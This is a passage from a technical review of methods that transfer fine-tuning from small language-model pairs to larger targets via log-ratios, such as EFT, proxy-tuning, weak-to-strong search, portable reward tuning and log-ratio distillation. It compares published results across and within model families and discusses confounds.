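However, this setting removes most of what could go wrong. The output is one token, so errors can't build up and the target never writes a passage unfamiliar to the small models, which should also find all four answer letters plausible. The articles were chosen for these questions, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge by calling the small model an oracle. GPT-3.5 is also a chat model that had already undergone its own fine-tuning. The 2.3-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how a log-ratio from Llama-2 would affect a long answer.

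The losses that Fan and colleagues measured on TruthfulQA and MMLU with the TinyLlama pair are also cross-family results, because a different group pretrained TinyLlama, though it shares Llama-2's vocabulary. TinyLlama is also much smaller than their 7B source model, so its size may account for the losses.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They used two source pairs of the same size that share a vocabulary with Llama-2. The Tulu pair descends from Llama-2-7B and the Zephyr pair from Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. The two models in each pair differ only by direct preference optimization, so both log-ratios should be fairly close to reweighting. The targets were Llama-2 chat models, which they hoped to improve further.

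"Weak-to-Strong Search" tested EFT and its own method, weak-to-strong search, on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. The score is how often GPT-4 Turbo picks the method's response over one of its own, corrected for length. The paper also scored the responses with UltraRM, a model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

| Target | Source pair | Win rate: alone | EFT | Search | UltraRM: alone | EFT | Search |
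|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Tulu | 10.08 | 10.07 | 13.16 | 1.18 | 1.92 | 2.12 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Zephyr | 10.08 | 9.05 | 13.65 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 2.23 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Tulu | 16.18 | 16.58 | 19.04 | 1.90 | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Zephyr | 16.18 | 15.54 | 19.10 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 2.29 |

Under EFT, the pair from the other family lowered both win rates, by 1.0 and 0.6 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate in this range has a standard error of about a point, so neither drop is convincing alone. The difference between the pairs is clearer in the UltraRM scores, which rose by 0.74 and 0.47 with the Tulu pair but by only 0.06 and almost nothing with the Zephyr pair.

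In the search columns, where the same log-ratio was used only to choose between pieces of text the target had written, Zephyr did as well as Tulu. So the Zephyr pair probably didn't just have a worse reward. We would expect this result if the reward transferred across families but the size of the correction at each token did not, because ranking ignores the scale of the log-ratio and never gives the target a token it wouldn't have produced itself.

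Other differences between the pairs could still explain the result. Their developers used different instruction data, and the strength of the log-ratio also varied. Zhou and colleagues tried four strengths for each pair and reported results for the best one, which was 1 for Tulu and 4 for Zephyr. Since 4 was the highest they tried, a higher strength might work even better for Zephyr. Multiplying the log-ratio by 4 also multiplies any error in it by 4.

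### Using the log-ratio only to choose between texts

Weak-to-strong search uses the log-ratio to rank partial responses that the target model has written, so it works when the vocabularies differ. Best-of-N sampling also works in that case, but it applies the log-ratio only to finished responses.

In the simpler experiments, Zhou and colleagues tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, to write positive film reviews or good summaries of Reddit posts. They used its log-ratios to steer two larger GPT-2 models, as well as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A separate reward model supplied the training preferences and scored the results. On summaries, search was the best decoding method for every target and nearly matched direct tuning. On film reviews, EFT did better than search on targets whose vocabularies allowed its use, after the researchers had chosen the best of five strengths.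 They think the tasks differed because making a review positive often means changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", while a good summary requires choices over longer stretches of text.

The harder test applied the Zephyr and Tulu pairs to models that were already much better than either pair. Zephyr's tuned model had a win rate of 13.2%, and Tulu's had 9.5%.

| Target | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
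|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

Search improved every target. The only loss came from using the Tulu pair to choose among 16 finished responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it was half a point, which could be due to chance. Search uses more computation than ordinary sampling because the target writes several continuations and discards most of them. But Zhou and colleagues also tried a search guided by the target's own probabilities, and it changed the Llama-3 win rates by no more than a point in either direction, so the log-ratio was contributing something that the larger models lacked.

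These are the best results for moving a log-ratio to a stronger model from another family, but they leave the three faults of EFT mostly untested. Search only chooses among text that the target samples, so a spurious boost can't promote a token that the target would almost never write, but search also can't produce a format that the target never samples. The instruction-following targets were all fine-tuned already, so search only had to pick their better responses. It might do much less for an untuned base that rarely answers the question. Zhou and colleagues also couldn't compare these results with direct tuning, because they couldn't reproduce the small models' training on the large ones.

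### Combining models one byte at a time

A newer method lets the token-level formula work across models with different vocabularies. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) convert each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an ordinary English letter takes one. The 256 possible bytes are the same for every model.

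The conversion has to allow for tokens that run past the end of the text so far. If the text ends in "hypot", the model might be in the middle of "hypothesis" or "hypotenuse", or it might have finished one token and be about to start another. The program lists every valid way to split the text into tokens, allowing only the last token to extend past the end. It computes the probability of each split and adds up those that continue with the same byte. Checking neighbouring tokens is enough to rule out invalid splits, so the list stays short however long the text becomes. The result matches the original model's distribution over text, apart from any probability the model gives to invalid splits.

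Proxy-tuning then works as before, except that it uses bytes instead of tokens and normalizes at each byte. Like normalizing at each token, this can shift the relative weights of longer pieces of text.

Hayase and colleagues used OLMo2-1B and its instruction-tuned version to steer Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different developer, different pretraining text and a different vocabulary.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | OLMo2-1B, tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, proxy-tuned |
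|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The transfer beat both models by more than 20 points on mathematics and general knowledge, and matched the small tuned model on instruction-following. This shows that the token-level formula can work across families, even when their pretraining collections differ. The gains over OLMo2-1B can't come from the answer format alone, because the small tuned model had already learned the format. The larger base must have contributed knowledge or reasoning of its own.

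AlpacaEval gave the least encouraging result of the three. It tests open-ended writing, where replacing the base model should cause the largest errors, and a base eight times larger did not improve on the small model's score. The log-ratio in this test also compares the pretrained OLMo2-1B with its final tuned version, so it includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning as well as later training. That could limit the transfer of style even between models with the same pretraining.

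*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) also reports gains on mathematics for three targets from other families, after matching tokens that are spelled alike. Transfer between families has therefore worked well on mathematics so far, although mathematics was one of the weaker cases when Liu and colleagues compared proxy-tuning with direct tuning within Llama-2. The two findings are compatible, because a target can gain 20 points and still fall well short of direct tuning. Hayase and colleagues compare their result with the untuned base and the small tuned model, but not with a Llama-3.1-8B given the OLMo2 fine-tuning, so the size of any shortfall is unknown.

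## Is the difference in pretraining data the cause?

Two of the weaker results so far came from source pairs outside the target's family. The Zephyr pair, which descends from Mistral-7B, helped Llama-2 chat models less under EFT than the Tulu pair did, and the TinyLlama pair lowered Llama-2-13B's scores on TruthfulQA and MMLU. Differences in pretraining text could explain these results, but base models from different developers usually also differ in size, network design, vocabulary and fine-tuning, and any of these could reduce the gain from a log-ratio.

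### Other explanations for a loss across families

Model size is the obvious alternative explanation for the TinyLlama result. A model with 1.1 billion parameters usually learns less from fine-tuning than one with 7 billion, and it spreads its probability more widely. If size caused the loss, an equally small pair from the target's own family would lose about as much. Fan and colleagues could not test this because the smallest Llama-2 model has 7 billion parameters.

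A model's architecture affects how it generalises from its training text. For example, the softmax bottleneck is tighter in models with shorter hidden states. An effect of architecture would show up as a difference between two base models with the same pretraining text and size but different architectures.

When the vocabularies differ, converting between them can cause errors. Matching tokens by spelling leaves some tokens without a match, so the losses should be concentrated where the vocabularies split text differently. Numbers are a likely place, since the tokenizer of *Gemma 2* (2024), for instance, splits them into single digits, while other vocabularies have tokens for groups of digits. The byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues avoids the matching but renormalises several times per word. One could test whether this matters by combining three models that already share a vocabulary,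 once by token and once by byte, since any difference would come from the conversion.

The fine-tuning recipe includes the data, the training method and the strength of the KL penalty. Comparing two source pairs made from the same base with different recipes would show the recipe's effect. Tulu and Zephyr differ in both base and recipe, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

The target's own fine-tuning may also contribute. Zhou and colleagues applied their log-ratios to chat models, and Liu and colleagues applied theirs to GPT-3.5. Both targets had already been tuned, and that tuning may have favoured other habits. If it conflicts with the log-ratio, the loss should shrink when the same log-ratio is applied to the target's base model.

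Random starting weights could also explain some of the misbehavior. Two models pretrained on the same text from different starting weights disagree somewhat, most of all on rare tokens, so a log-ratio reward taken from one would work less well on the other. Only a drop larger than this is evidence that the difference in pretraining data is a cause.

### One family is not one pretraining run

Researchers usually use transfer within a model family as the control for transfer across families. This assumes that every size in a family was trained on the same text in the same way, but published training details show that this is often untrue.

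| Model | Pretraining tokens | Data or method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, 7B to 65B | 1 to 1.4 trillion | web data |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 trillion | 3% non-English web text, all French; 3% code |
| Falcon-40B | 1 trillion | 7.5% non-English web text in ten languages; 5% code |
| Falcon-180B | 3.5 trillion | 7.5% non-English web text in ten languages; 3.3% code |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 trillion | distilled from a larger model |
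| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | distilled from a larger model |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 trillion | ordinary next-token prediction |

The Llama-1 figures come from *A Survey of Large Language Models for European Languages* (2024). They cover only the amount of text, so they don't show whether the mixture changed with size.

The pretraining mixture did change between Falcon models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes all three models as trained mostly on web data, but the breakdown in *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) shows differences in language and code. Falcon-180B's data included about 260 billion tokens of non-English web text, in languages that include German, Spanish and Polish, while Falcon-7B's included about 45 billion, all in French. Mitchell and colleagues applied a log-ratio from the 7B model to the 180B model and counted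 the result as transfer within a family. Their prompts were in English, so the difference in languages probably did little harm. If the same pair were answering in Polish, it would clearly have the mismatch that people expect between families.

The Gemma 2 models differ in pretraining method as well as in the amount of data. The 27B model was trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as the 2B model. If the mixture was the same, a phrase that occurs once per trillion tokens came up about 13 times for the large model and twice for the small one. The small model was also trained by distillation, which means it learned to match a larger model's probabilities for the next token instead of predicting the token that actually came next. In the developers' own test, a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with distillation and 60.3 without it. For a 1-billion-parameter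 model, distillation lowered perplexity (e raised to the average loss in nats) on held-out text from 17 to 15, which is a drop in loss of about 0.13 nats per token. So the pretraining method can appreciably change a base model's probabilities even when its size is fixed.

It is hard to predict whether distilling a small base from a large one helps or hurts a log-ratio. The small base may end up closer to the large target, which should make the transfer safer. But the distillation loss in *Gemma 2* is of a kind that leaves the student more diffuse than its teacher, according to Zucchet and Linderman's result. In the Nudging comparison, proxy-tuning from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-27B closed a smaller share of the gap to direct tuning than the Llama-2 transfer did. The difference in pretraining might be responsible, but so might the fine-tuning. Google DeepMind used answers written mostly by a larger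 model, distilled again on the small model's own outputs, added reinforcement learning, and averaged several finished models, so the resulting log-ratio contains much more than a change of format.

The practice continued in the next generation. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B, again with distillation. At each position, the models train on 256 of the teacher's logits, sampled from a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. The sample seldom includes improbable tokens, so this training may do little to make their probabilities accurate, and log-ratios are least reliable on those tokens.

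The family label is also unreliable because models from different families may share a good deal of pretraining text if their developers started from the same archive. Malartic and colleagues note that developers moved from curated collections to large ones built mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They name RefinedWeb, used for Falcon, and RedPajama as examples. Comparing same-family with cross-family transfer therefore means comparing two unmeasured differences in pretraining data, and the cross-family difference need not be much larger. If the two kinds of transfer work equally well, that doesn't rule out pretraining data as the cause, because both involve a mismatch. It would be more informative to measure how far apart the two base models are on the text in question, which is the quantity ε in Proposition 3.2 of *Portable Reward Tuning*.

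### Training the reward explicitly

The experiments in that paper come closest to a controlled test. Chijiwa and colleagues compare EFT with their own method, portable reward tuning, which replaces the source pair with a single network that outputs a reward for every token or label.

Training works as follows. For each example, the program runs the source base, whose weights stay fixed, and the reward network. It adds the reward to the base's log-probability for every possible answer and applies softmax, which gives

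output(y | x) ∝ b_S(y | x) × exp(r(x, y))

It then compares this output with the correct answer y\*, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and adjusts only the reward network. Written out, the loss is

−log b_S(y\* | x) − r(x, y\*) + log( mean of exp(r) under b_S )

The first term doesn't depend on the reward network. The last term is at least the mean of r under b_S, by Jensen's inequality. Training therefore raises the reward of the correct answer and tends to lower the average reward of the answers the base would have given. Moving to a new base means replacing b_S with b_T and keeping r.

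The main benefit is speed, since generation needs two models instead of EFT's three. In slides about the work, the developers report that this cut running time by 24% to 32% for image models and by about 7% to 30% for language models. Training took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

An explicit reward sounds as if it should be free of the source base's preferences, but it isn't. The loss is lowest when b_S × exp(r), after renormalising, equals the distribution p\* of the demonstrations. At that point

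r = log p\* − log b_S + constant

which is the log-ratio under replacement, with the source base's prior still in it. In the earlier three-token example, a perfectly trained reward network would output −1.79, 0.98 and 0, up to a constant. On the target base, these rewards give token 3 the same 51% as EFT, when direct tuning would give it 10%. The method changes how the correction is stored, and the correction still depends on where b_S started.

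It also does not solve the problem of improbable tokens. The gradient for a token's reward is the token's current probability, minus 1 if it is the correct answer. A token that never appears in the demonstrations and has almost no probability under the output therefore gets almost no direct training. Its reward depends on where the network started and how it generalises from other tokens. According to the slides, the reward network starts with the source base's weights. If its raw logits serve as the first rewards, then r begins as log b_S plus a constant, and the combined model begins as the square of b_S, renormalised. The small model's preferences would then remain in the reward with a plus sign where training leaves the network unchanged, although they appear with a minus sign where training fits the demonstrations perfectly.

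*Fine-Tune Once, Reuse Across Models* sets a stricter requirement: treating the base as a prior in Bayes' rule, the fine-tuning factor must be the same whichever prior it multiplies. The paper proves that such factors exist for certain classes of distributions. The ideal case is when the priors and the updated distributions all belong to one exponential family (a class that includes the bell curves). Its method, BTransfer, works with distributions over a model's weights, so the proof doesn't cover token probabilities. A portable reward should still meet the same requirement, but fitting r against a single base does nothing to enforce it.

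### Changing the data and keeping the network

Chijiwa and colleagues' image experiments come close to isolating the effect of pretraining data. They used CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures and can classify a picture by comparing it with the text of each label. CLIP models with the same architecture have been trained on different collections, and the experiments covered OpenAI's private collection and three public ones, LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B. The test tasks were to identify the model of a car, the species of a bird or the kind of flower.

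In one set of tests, the source was a medium-sized network called ViT-B-16, pretrained on LAION-400M. The targets changed the data, the network or both. The slides give these results for the bird test:

| Target network | Target's pretraining data | What changed | Portable reward tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-400M | nothing | on a par with direct tuning and EFT |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | data | on a par with direct tuning and EFT |
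| ViT-L-14 | LAION-400M | network | slightly below direct tuning |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | data and network | slightly below direct tuning |

With a new network, the transfer still beat the target's zero-shot accuracy (its accuracy with no tuning for the task). If pretraining data were the main obstacle, the second row should show a loss and the third should not, but the results show the opposite.

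The third row is harder to interpret because ViT-L-14 is larger than ViT-B-16, so the network's size changes too. Tuning a larger network directly probably gives higher accuracy, which makes the standard harder to meet even if the reward transfers just as well. A reward network the size of ViT-B-16 can supply only what a network of that size learned about birds.

The second row is good evidence that a change of data need not matter, but the test was mild because LAION assembled both collections from the web. Other experiments made a larger change, moving rewards from OpenAI's collection to the public ones while keeping ViT-B-16 throughout. Chijiwa and colleagues report that across their experiments portable reward tuning reached accuracy comparable to EFT's and made use of the better targets.

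Classification also avoids most of the difficulties of language. The model makes one prediction per picture, so errors can't build up. The labels are a short list of species or car models, and a reasonable target gives most plausible ones some probability. Each picture has a single correct label, so under replacement the two bases matter much less than they would in open-ended writing.

### From Qwen2 to Qwen2.5

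The language experiments are closer to the intended use. Chijiwa and colleagues trained a reward on Qwen2-0.5B with Tulu v2, a large instruction-following dataset, and applied it to Qwen2.5 bases with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They treat this move as an update to a model with better pretraining data. Portable reward tuning scored above the untuned targets on both GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions.

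The 0.5B target is the most useful one here because the new base has the same number of parameters as the old one. The gain shows that a reward can still help after a change of pretraining data within one developer's series. But improving on the untuned base is a weak test, since a reward from an instruction-tuned model can train a base to lay out its reasoning even if many of the reward's finer corrections are wrong.

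In the paper's worked example, a reward from Llama-3.2-1B steered Llama-3-8B through a problem about three people's candies. After working out that Robert has 27, the model had to say how many James has, which is 6 more. The untuned base's most likely next token was "33", the correct number. With the reward, the most likely token became "6", the start of "6 + 27 = 33", so the reward made the model show a step it could already do. The steered model reached the correct final answer, 21, while the untuned base had answered only "18".

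The same experiments allow a sharper comparison. Chijiwa and colleagues also trained a reward on Qwen2.5-0.5B and applied it to the larger Qwen2.5 bases. On the 7B target, for example, this reward can be compared with the one trained on Qwen2-0.5B. The two source bases are the same size and the demonstrations are the same, so most of the usual confounds are gone and the main difference is between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Chijiwa and colleagues discuss the two cases separately, as "upscaling" and "updating", and measure each against the untuned target. Even a direct comparison would leave one ambiguity. Qwen2.5-0.5B may be a better model than Qwen2-0.5B and learn more from the demonstrations, in which case its reward would transfer better for reasons unrelated to any mismatch with the target.

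### Making the reward flatter

If a reward reflects too much of its source base, one remedy is to keep it from being more specific than necessary. Chijiwa and colleagues tried this with an entropy regulariser. They normalise exp(r) over all answers to get a distribution, then subtract α times its entropy from the loss. A larger α pushes the rewards for each input closer to a constant, and a constant reward leaves any base unchanged. They were motivated by a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about performance on new data, which is tighter when the tuned model stays close to its base.

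As α increased, the reward network became less accurate at classifying flowers by itself, but the combined model generally did not get worse and sometimes improved, both on flowers and on GSM8K. The developers argue in their slides that portable reward tuning is therefore more than an ensemble, where making one model weaker would usually make the combined result worse. Their intuition is that a flatter reward has fewer quirks and corrects the target only as much as necessary. This fits the concern about starting the reward network from the source base's weights, since the penalty would remove leftover preferences that the task doesn't need.

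But the penalty can't add a missing correction, such as the one for token 3 in the three-token example. With α = 0.1, the best reward for that example raises token 3's share on the target from 51% to 55%, further from the correct 10%. Chijiwa and colleagues found that the best α varied with the task and the model, and they say the regulariser may not be practical yet. Choosing α for a new base would require test results on that base.

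### Image generators that share a latent space

Xie and colleagues' experiments with their method, AlignGraft, offer another way to partly separate the causes. Their experiments with Stable Diffusion and video models changed the size of the model. They also moved a log-ratio between two image generators of the same size and family, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Krea. FLUX.1-Krea had separate later training and had not been tuned for the reward in question.

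The reward was HPS v2.1, a model's estimate of which pictures people prefer. Tuning raised the source model's score from 0.3087 to 0.3463. Adding the source pair's velocity difference to FLUX.1-Krea raised its score from 0.3051 to 0.3314, about 70% of the source's gain. In the video experiment, with the same reward and the same strength of 1, the larger model gained as much as the small one had. This comparison would suggest that a change of training history reduces the gain more than a change of size does, the reverse of the CLIP result, but the two experiments differ in almost everything else, including how the source models were tuned. FLUX.1-Krea might also have gained more at a higher strength, since the preference rewards on Stable Diffusion worked best at strengths of about 2 to 4. Without a directly tuned FLUX.1-Krea for comparison, it isn't clear that even direct tuning would have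 matched the source's gain.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward belongs to the shared latent space, the compressed form in which these models represent pictures, rather than to one checkpoint. A single pair of sibling models can't establish that. Besides a shared latent space, their method requires all three models to use the same prompt encoders and add noise in the same way during training. Otherwise their velocities refer to different things and can't be meaningfully added. The target must also be able to produce whatever the tuned source model produces, and the ratio can be trusted only where the models' supports overlap. Outside that region, Xie and colleagues describe the ratio as unconstrained extrapolation by the networks.

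AlignGraft requires generators to share a latent space, prompt encoders and a noise process. This is similar to EFT's requirement of a shared vocabulary, but harder to meet. Generators that share all three usually come from one family, as all the models in these experiments do. The FLUX.1-Krea experiment therefore tests a difference in later training between related models. AlignGraft can't yet be applied to generators with unrelated pretraining unless they meet these requirements.

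## Does training the target on the log-ratio avoid the mismatch?

Several 2026 methods use the log-ratio to train the target instead of correcting its probabilities at every token. The source pair scores the target's own responses, and a KL penalty keeps the target near its base. But this still trains the target toward the distribution that EFT samples from.

### The same formula as a training goal

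At each prefix, Fu and colleagues train the target to maximise

mean of log(t_S / b_S) − λ × KL(output ‖ b_T)

Here the output is the target's current distribution, the mean is over tokens drawn from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network could represent any distribution, the best output would be the EFT formula with a coefficient of 1/λ on the log-ratio. A target that reached this optimum with λ = 1 would have all the faults of EFT. The token-by-token approximation also remains, because Feng and colleagues reward each token with only its own log-ratio, not those of later tokens. The ideal result is therefore still the formula for single tokens, not the one for whole responses.

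As the decomposition by Fu and colleagues showed, training on the log-ratio does avoid the term log(b_S/b_T), which pulls the target toward the small base under imitation (here, ordinary on-policy distillation from the tuned source model). But the log-ratio still depends on b_S unless tuning purely reweighted the source base. Rewriting the average log-ratio shows how:

mean of log(t_S / b_S) = KL(output ‖ b_S) − KL(output ‖ t_S)

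The target gets more reward by moving toward t_S or away from b_S. This reward measures progress from the source base, but the target starts from a different base.

In practice, training stops long before the optimum (after 300 steps in most runs by Feng and colleagues), and the early steps don't transfer all errors equally. If the logits at one prefix could move freely, the first step would change each token's logit in proportion to p × (r − r̄), where p is the token's probability under the target, r is its log-ratio and r̄ is the mean log-ratio. In the earlier examples, the spurious token had a probability of 1% and a ratio of 100, so it gets an upward push of about 0.05. The right name had a probability of 60% and a ratio of 0.01, so it gets a downward push of 1.1, 24 times as strong. Short training should therefore protect the target from most spurious boosts, but much less from losing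 facts that the small models never learned.

### Transfer among Qwen3 models

Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for mathematics, code and instruction following, one skill at a time. They then either trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the tuned model or trained it on the tuned model's log-ratio. The mathematics column averages four competition tests, and the code column averages three tests.

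| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| 1.7B, tuned | 25.5 | 29.0 | 46.3 |
| 8B, imitating the 1.7B | 28.3 | 35.8 | 47.7 |
| 8B, log-ratio from the 1.7B | 36.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| 4B, tuned | 46.5 | 29.9 | 56.1 |
| 8B, imitating the 4B | 43.6 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| 8B, log-ratio from the 4B | 47.5 | 35.3 | 56.3 |

Training on the log-ratio worked better than imitation in five of the six comparisons. The exception was instruction following with the 1.7B source, where the 8B target did slightly worse than the small tuned model.

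Some of the advantage comes from the penalty, not from subtracting log b_S. Fu and colleagues also tried imitation with the same penalty, which ideally produces a blend of the two models, t_S^(1/λ) × b_T^(1 − 1/λ). They tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems a year. With λ = 1.5, the penalty raised imitation's score from 41.0 to 46.2 on the 2024 problems and from 34.4 to 39.4 on the 2025 problems. The log-ratio scored 50.8 and 42.1, so the penalty alone closed more than half of the gap between plain imitation and the log-ratio in each year. Fu and colleagues had chosen λ in preliminary experiments on mathematics, which may slightly favour the log-ratio on these tests.

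They then compared the small model's log-ratio with D_T, the change that direct tuning makes in the target. To obtain D_T, they trained Qwen3-8B for 400 steps with reinforcement learning in mathematics. They had the untuned 8B model write 2,048 responses and computed the correlation between each candidate per-token reward and D_T within each response.

| Reward from the tuned 1.7B model | Mean Pearson correlation | Mean Spearman correlation |
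|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio against its own base | 0.631 | 0.317 |
| Imitation (log-ratio against the 8B base) | 0.462 | 0.287 |

Pearson correlation is sensitive to extreme values, while Spearman correlation uses only the ranking. The log-ratio leads clearly on Pearson but only slightly on Spearman, which suggests that it mainly does better on the few tokens that tuning changes most. Neither correlation shows whether the log-ratio has the right overall size. Both also compare tokens at different prefixes, whereas the output depends on how the log-ratio ranks alternatives at the same prefix. A correlation of 0.631 is encouraging, but it can't be converted into an error in nats, and it comes from two models in one family.

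The best penalty depended on the source. Curves fitted to the average of eight mathematics tests peaked near λ = 1.08 for the 4B source and 1.57 for the 1.7B source, so the smaller model's log-ratio worked best at about 64% of its full strength. Under replacement, a difference in spread would have the opposite effect, because a diffuse small base yields corrections that are too weak. The smaller model's log-ratio may have been noisier, or it may have favoured methods that suit a 1.7B model. Its unknown scale could also explain the result, and two sources are too few to establish a rule.

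A lower penalty brought the target closer to the EFT distribution, which Fu and colleagues call a virtual teacher. The target scored best at intermediate penalties, so getting as close as possible to EFT did not give the best results, even within one model family.

The log-ratio also still transferred through an intermediate base model. Training Qwen3-1.7B on the 4B model's log-ratio, and then Qwen3-8B on the resulting change in the 1.7B model, gave 43.9 in mathematics, compared with 47.5 for direct transfer from the 4B model to the 8B model. Combining skills was less reliable. When Fu and colleagues trained one 8B target on all three log-ratios from the 1.7B models, mathematics and code improved by one to two points over separate training, but instruction following fell from 45.1 to 38.8.

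*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides a check on the decomposition. If the source and target share a base, log(b_S/b_T) is zero and the log-ratio should have no advantage over imitation. In three such cases, the two methods' peak gains differed by at most 0.7 points. The log-ratio's largest advantage came when a 0.5B source trained a 3B target, which gained 12.4 points from the log-ratio and 8.2 from imitation. A tuned 3B source raised the same target by 20.5 points. The log-ratio from the 0.5B model produced about 60% of that gain, and the log-ratio from a 1.5B model produced 89%. Few other experiments estimate this share.

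The transfer can score higher than direct tuning, which may stop early. Qwen3-8B scored 44.5 in mathematics after 400 steps of direct reinforcement learning, three points below the transfer from the 4B model. In another comparison by Fu and colleagues, the transfer beat direct tuning only after the 4B source had trained for 1,200 steps. Tuning the 4B source for 500 steps took 193 hours and the transfer took 25, while direct tuning took 165, so the method saves computation only when the same source is reused for at least two targets.

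### Keeping to reliable log-ratios

Feng and colleagues asked whether a small source pair can improve a target that is already better than the tuned source model. Their method, Direct-OPD, used JustRL-1.5B, which other developers had trained from R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. JustRL-1.5B scores 51.3 on AIME 2024 and 37.5 on AIME 2025.

| Target | AIME 2024, before | After | AIME 2025, before | After |
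|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Imitating JustRL-1.5B instead lowered R1-Distill-7B from 56.7 to about 50 on AIME 2024, roughly the small model's own level. A second source pair, made from Nemotron-1.5B with different data and a different training recipe, raised Qwen3-1.7B by 10.7 points and R1-Distill-7B by 4.9. Feng and colleagues also found that tuning the 1.5B model and transferring the result gave better scores than running reinforcement learning directly on R1-Distill-7B for the same number of steps, and took about half the time.

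Feng and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both set the KL penalty to zero in their own reinforcement learning runs, so their tuned source models need not be pure reweightings of their bases. The results in *RL's Razor* suggest that such training can still produce models close to pure reweightings.

Direct-OPD limits the log-ratio to the target's 16 most probable tokens at each prefix. It rescales their probabilities to add up to one and updates all 16, weighting each log-ratio by the token's probability. Using all 16 makes the updates less noisy than using only the sampled token. The limit also excludes most tokens outside the target's effective support, but the small models' probabilities for the remaining tokens can still be unreliable. A token with 1% probability under the target will often be among the 16, even if its probability under the source base is one in a million.

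Feng and colleagues adjust the penalty during training because the scale of the log-ratio is unknown. A controller raises the penalty by 1% when the probability-weighted log-ratio in a batch is positive on average and lowers it by 1% when the average is negative, within limits of 0.5 and 2.5. By the identity above, a positive average means that the target is closer to t_S than to b_S, though only approximately, because the calculation covers only 16 tokens. The controller therefore tends to keep the target about equally far from the two small models. This prevents training from pushing the log-ratio ever higher, which is useful because a larger average log-ratio did not reliably go with better answers. But there is no obvious reason why the midpoint should be best for a target stronger than both small models.

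The length of the training responses mattered too. After 40 steps with a fixed penalty, Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.8 on the AIME problems when its training responses stopped at about 2,000 tokens and 45.6 when they stopped at about 6,000. Feng and colleagues took 64 long responses and measured how far training had shifted the targets' likely tokens toward those that JustRL-1.5B favours over its base. Training with the 2,000-token limit shifted the target over the full length of about 16,000 tokens, well beyond the positions used in training. Training with the 6,000-token limit shifted it further but gave worse answers.

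The result fits what Feng and colleagues suspect, that log-ratios become unreliable late in long responses. But longer responses also supply up to three times as many scored tokens per step, so the target may instead have moved too far under the same penalty. Fu and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens and still got large gains. But they ran Qwen3 in its non-thinking mode, which omits the long reasoning before the answer, so many of their responses were probably much shorter than the limit.

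*Waypoint-OPD* (2026) uses a third checkpoint, saved partway through the source model's reinforcement learning, to try to identify unreliable log-ratios. If early and late training changed the model's preferences in the same direction at a prefix, the method gives the overall log-ratio more weight, because an accidental change is less likely to continue in one direction. The paper reports gains over the plain log-ratio on mathematics and code for three sizes of Qwen3. However, a consistent change in the source model can still be wrong for the target.

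Feng and colleagues say that training the target on the log-ratio can fail if the source model's improvement is not meaningful on text the target writes. This condition is right in principle, but a developer cannot check it directly before training.

### Fixed responses and training without a penalty

An earlier method trained on existing responses, which spares the target from writing new ones. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, or WSPO, minimised

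[ λ × log(output / b_T) − log(t_S / b_S) ]² / length

for whole responses from a fixed dataset. The loss makes the target's change match the small model's change, up to the factor λ. It omits the normalising constant for each prompt, so the two sides generally can't match on every possible response, only approximately on those in the dataset. If the target prefers to write something else, the loss provides no direct check on the result.

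Zhu and colleagues tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct by direct preference optimization and transferred the change to Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The 7B model's score on Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult user requests, rose from 39.7 to 49.6, although the small model's had risen only from 2.4 to 4.0. Direct preference optimization of the 7B model on the same data gave 39.3. A log-ratio from a 0.5B source pair also raised the 7B model's score, to 45.0, even though preference training had not improved the 0.5B model's score. The change in a small model's score therefore poorly predicts how its log-ratio will affect a larger model.

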